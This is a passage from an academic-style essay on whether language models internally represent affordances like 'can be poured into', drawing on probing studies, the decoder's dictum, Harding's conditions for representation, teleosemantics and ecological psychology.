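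Even if the swap succeeds, the direction may encode only lids. To check, the researcher could learn the direction from sentences about lids and test it on containers where pouring is impossible or pointless for other reasons, such as being upside down or already full. If the direction also changed the answers about these containers, it would encode something closer to the affordance.

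## When decodable information counts as representation

Suppose a probe on a language model's activations can identify which objects people can pour things into. It works on objects it was not trained on and is more accurate than the same probe on static word vectors. Whether the model represents these facts still depends on what it takes for an internal state to represent something, which philosophers dispute.

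### The decoder's dictum

One long-standing view is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on this view, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. Probes detect this kind of information, so a successful probe for pouring would be enough to show that a model represents that affordance.

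Neuroscientists faced the same question earlier. They train classifiers on patterns of brain activity to work out what a person is looking at, and they often take successful decoding as strong evidence that the pattern represents the decoded information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named this inference the "decoder's dictum".

There is a good argument for the dictum. The brain has to use its own signals, and one group of neurons plausibly combines the signals from another as a weighted sum. A linear classifier does the same, so the brain can probably use whatever information the classifier finds. Researchers therefore distrusted more powerful classifiers, which might extract information that no neuron could.

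The argument looks even stronger for a transformer, whose later layers multiply activations by weight matrices. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt and the later layers to an adult, who can surely follow any clues the child can.

Ritchie and colleagues nevertheless argue that the dictum is false, because even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy": they use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Even when the brain does represent what a classifier decodes, the classifier may be relying on something else. For example, V1, an early visual area, is known to represent the orientation of lines, and classifiers can decode orientation from scans of it. But the scans are too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that encode orientation. The classifier may rely on slight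 unevenness in how the scan samples those columns, on large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field, or on activity caused by the edges of the image.

Both high and low decoding accuracy can mislead about what a brain area represents. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5, an area specialised for motion. In macaques, researchers could not tell from scans of one area whose face a monkey was seeing, although recordings from single neurons show that the area strongly represents face identity.

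Part of this criticism does not apply to language models, because researchers can read every activation exactly. But their probes can still use any information that predicts the label. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using LLaMA's activations. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate, but did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, and some scored below chance. They had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

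The scavenger-hunt argument is also incomplete, because it shows only that the later layers could have learned to read the information about pouring, not that they do read it. Yetman's own account therefore requires more than a successful probe.

A probe's labels may also divide things up differently from the model. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary codes of numbers from their decimal features. The decoding worked because the two systems map onto each other, even though the binary codes contain no decimal features. A probe for pouring could likewise build its label by combining "hollow" and "open at the top", as with the locked chest.

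Ritchie and colleagues propose connecting the structure of the activity to behaviour through a psychological model. For example, people respond faster to a picture when its brain pattern lies further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard model of decisions predicts. Similarly, a language model should answer questions about pouring more confidently for objects that lie further from the probe's boundary. This match would be better evidence of representation than accuracy alone, but not conclusive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two models can arrange their internal states in similar ways without responding to the same property of the input.

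### Harding's three conditions

Researchers can intervene on a language model far more precisely than on a brain. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses this precision to turn ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into experiments. Harding proposes that a set of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and an activation could misrepresent the property.

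A probe tests whether the information is there. Let Z be the label (can or can't be poured into), h the activation, and L the probe's average loss on new objects, measured in bits. Then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the objects can be poured into, H(Z) is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits would then show that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about pouring.

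Testing whether the model uses the information is harder because nobody knows how the later layers decode it, if they do. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways those layers might decode it. Her test changes the activation so that every plausible probe for pouring gives less certain predictions, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the change. For example, if the model normally gives "yes" a probability of 99% when asked whether someone can pour tea into a cup, that probability should move towards 50%. A switch from "yes" to "certainly" would not be evidence that the model uses information about pouring.

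No experiment can check every possible probe or every other property, so Harding offers this as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. Some properties may also be impossible to separate. If every change to "can be poured into" also changes "holds liquid", she accepts that there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

The third condition concerns misrepresentation. Suppose a model outputs "no" when asked whether people can pour anything into a gravy boat, and a probe for pouring also labels the gravy boat "no", perhaps because its activation resembles those for other boats. The researcher changes the activation so that the probes for pouring predict "yes" and the other probes' predictions stay the same. If the model now gives the right answer, the original activation misrepresented the gravy boat. If the answer doesn't change, the mistake came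 from somewhere else. Misrepresentation differs from having no representation, in which case the activations would carry no information about pouring for any object.

The possibility of error matters because it distinguishes representation from mere correlation. Smoke is correlated with fire, but smoke without fire isn't an error. A state that represents a gravy boat as impossible to pour into is wrong, because you can pour liquid into a gravy boat.

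Yetman's account requires that the information be available to the system, that using it enable robust behaviour, and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour. It doesn't require that the state be able to be wrong. He argues that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. A map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works for a driver who stays on the highways, while a driver who reads a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost. These examples show that error and failure don't always occur together. But the faulty map is still wrong about the side streets, so the examples don't show that something could be a map without being able to be wrong.

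Yetman also disagrees with Harding about whether a representation can be specific to one task. By her conditions, a model might represent pouring for answering questions but not for writing stories. Yetman wants a representation to help explain behaviour wherever the property is relevant, just as a map helps its owner get between any two points in the city. By his standard, a state that affects answers to only one wording of one question would be weak evidence of representation, even if the intervention worked perfectly.

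### What the state is for

Both accounts need a way to decide what a state is about. The activation at "cup" carries information about pouring, but also about drinking, kitchens, breakable things and the word "cup". *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) explains that choosing the strongest correlation won't work, because a brain state usually correlates best with other brain states, even though it may represent a distant predator. Likewise, the activation at "cup" will correlate better with the word than with anything people do with cups.

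The philosopher Ruth Millikan looks instead at what uses the state. Her best-known example is the dance a honeybee does in the hive to show where it found nectar. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send other bees 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, flying there helped the colony to survive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar there. If a bee dances this way when there is no nectar there, the dance is false, even if the bees that follow it find something else to eat.

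The account explains error well, and it doesn't require the bees to interpret anything. But it needs a consumer, an identifiable part of the system that reads the state and acts on it. Shea doubts that brains can be divided this way, because their areas connect in every direction. Transformers present a similar difficulty, because many components in later layers read the same activation and each adds its own result for others to read.

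Shea's own account, which does not require a consumer, starts from outcomes that a system achieves across varied conditions because evolution, learning from feedback or the system's own survival has stabilised them. A state's content is given by the correlation that most directly explains this achievement. For example, a frog's retinal cells fire in response to small black things, which are usually flies. The cells' correlation with food explains the frog's success directly, whereas their correlation with small black things explains it only if we add that such things tend to be food. The cells therefore represent food.

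Some indeterminacy remains about what an internal state represents. Shea describes a toy vehicle that learns to drive to a charging point. One of its internal states correlates equally well with the location of the charging point and with the location of somewhere worth reaching, and he accepts that nothing settles which of these it represents. A language model's internal state might be indeterminate in the same way between "can be poured into" and "holds liquid" if the model never deals with a case in which the two differ.

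### When the only output is text

The bees' success depends on nectar, but a language model only produces words. Shea's test, applied to pouring, gives a different result for each kind of success that training might have stabilised.

| System | What counts as success | Correlation that explains it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to predict text | the predicted word is the one the writer used | which words writers use around "cup" |
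| Chatbot trained on people's ratings | the rater approves of the answer | what raters believe about cups |
| Agent trained in a text game | the command works and earns points | which objects the game lets players pour into |
| Robot trained to serve tea | the tea ends up in the object | which objects the robot can pour tea into |

The first row is the reverse of the frog's case. The fact that people can pour tea into cups helps explain the model's success only when combined with the fact that writers describe what people do. The correlation with words explains that success without this second fact. On this reading, the states of a model trained only to predict text are about text, however accurately a probe can decode pouring from them.

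Someone who thinks the state is about cups can reply that explaining it in terms of words is no simpler. Writers say that people fill cups, empty them, spill from them and drink from them, and a single fact about cups accounts for all of these patterns. A model that encoded this fact could predict sentences with wordings absent from its training data. That would be a reason to credit the model with a state that unifies many patterns, but writers would still have to supply the link between cups and sentences.

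Further training may affect whether decodable information counts as representation. Harding reports Mollo and Millière's suggestion that current tuning methods give models tasks that involve the world as well as text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that a system's states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. But the source of the feedback matters. If raters wrongly believed that people can't pour hot tea into a glass, training would reward the model for agreeing with them. If the reward depended on an actual attempt at pouring, the model would not be rewarded for that false belief.

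Accounts that depend on a system's history have the odd consequence that two identical systems can differ in whether they represent anything. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", a perfect copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. Similarly, suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both models, yet on a strictly historical account only the trained model's states would be about anything. Harding's tests would not distinguish the two models, because the researcher chooses the task.

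Another approach holds that a state's content is determined by its relations to the model's other states. The state for pouring would be about pouring because it leads the model to predict that a tilted jug will spill, a full cup will overflow and a sieve will leak. This suits language models, which have many such relations but cannot physically handle objects. However, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses the word "and" to illustrate a difficulty. A state expresses "and" only if the two things it joins already have content. The relations between "pour", "spill" and "overflow" could therefore be only about words unless something connects at least some of them to liquids. Harding describes two ways to make this connection. One adds a separate account of reference, such as a causal one, and the other also counts relations between the model's states and the world.

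*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) suggests testing these ideas on cases where content and the statistics of text diverge. For example, people often write about pouring money into a project or energy into a campaign, but seldom about pouring water into a boot. A state that groups "project" with "jug" and leaves out "boot" tracks the word "pour", while one that groups "boot" with "jug" and leaves out "project" tracks something about hollow objects, even if the model learned it entirely from text.

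### An affordance for whom?

Even if the state passes all these tests and is about cups, it might not be about an affordance, which for Gibson is relative to an agent's body. He also held that animals perceive affordances directly, without building inner representations of them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most psychologists in his tradition still regard affordances as features of the environment, not as mental representations.

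On the strongest version of this view, a probe cannot find an affordance inside a language model, because the affordance is a relation between the cup and someone able to lift a jug. A person perceives that relation by looking and moving. A language model does neither, so it has access only to descriptions of the affordance.

A state can still be about an affordance. The sentence "Ana can reach the top shelf" describes a relation between Ana and a shelf, and someone can believe it without having seen either. The ecological account explains how animals detect affordances when they act, but leaves open whether other things can describe them. The question is unsettled even within the ecological tradition. *Affordances and Intentionality* (Anderson and Chemero, 2009) defends a theory of representations that guide action, while acknowledging that affordances are prominent in accounts that reject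 representations.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, proposes that some representations both describe and direct. A list used for shopping directs what goes into the bag, while a list used as an inventory describes what is already there. In a robot, a single state could do both by registering that a cup is open and starting the pouring. In a language model that only answers questions, a state that registers that the cup is open would be more like the inventory.

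The harder problem is the missing agent. Psychologists disagree about what kind of thing an affordance is. Some treat it as a disposition of the object, as solubility is a disposition of sugar. *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003) rejects that definition and assigns affordances to the animal and its environment together. Anthony Chemero, also in 2003, treated them as relations between an organism's abilities and features of its situation. In his version, the fact has a place for the agent, which can be written as

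A(o, g, s): agent g can pour something into object o in situation s

A probe for pouring uses one label per object, P(o), which leaves out g and s. Pairing "pour" with "cup" leaves them out too. If the state is the same whether the text is about an adult, a toddler or a crow, it seems unable to represent a relation that differs between them.

The best reply is that a representation needn't mention everything it is about. A town clock shows three o'clock without naming a time zone, and it works because everyone who reads it is in the same one. "Edible" on a packet of mushrooms means edible for people. In the same way, the state could represent a fact about what people can do:

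P(o) is true if A(o, g, s) holds for most adults g in ordinary situations s

This is a fact that a model can get wrong. It also differs from a record of what people usually do with objects, because it includes boots among the things people can pour water into, although they rarely do.

But this reply limits what the state can represent. The agent comes from the people who use the model or wrote its training text, just as the time zone comes from the town, so the state can't be right or wrong about any particular person. It is the same for a toddler or a crow as for an adult. It also assumes an ordinary situation, so it doesn't distinguish an upright cup from an upside-down one. The content that remains fits fairly well with the view that affordances are dispositions of objects. On Chemero's view, it is a generalisation over affordances and not a representation of any one of them.

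Unlike a static vector, an activation could in principle encode information about the agent. Riding is a better test of this than pouring, because an adult can pour into almost anything that a toddler can. A toddler can ride a small tricycle but not a full-sized bicycle, while an adult can ride the bicycle but is too big to pedal the tricycle. As with the keys and locks, a linear probe could get all four cases right for new riders and vehicles only if the activations encoded how the two fit together.
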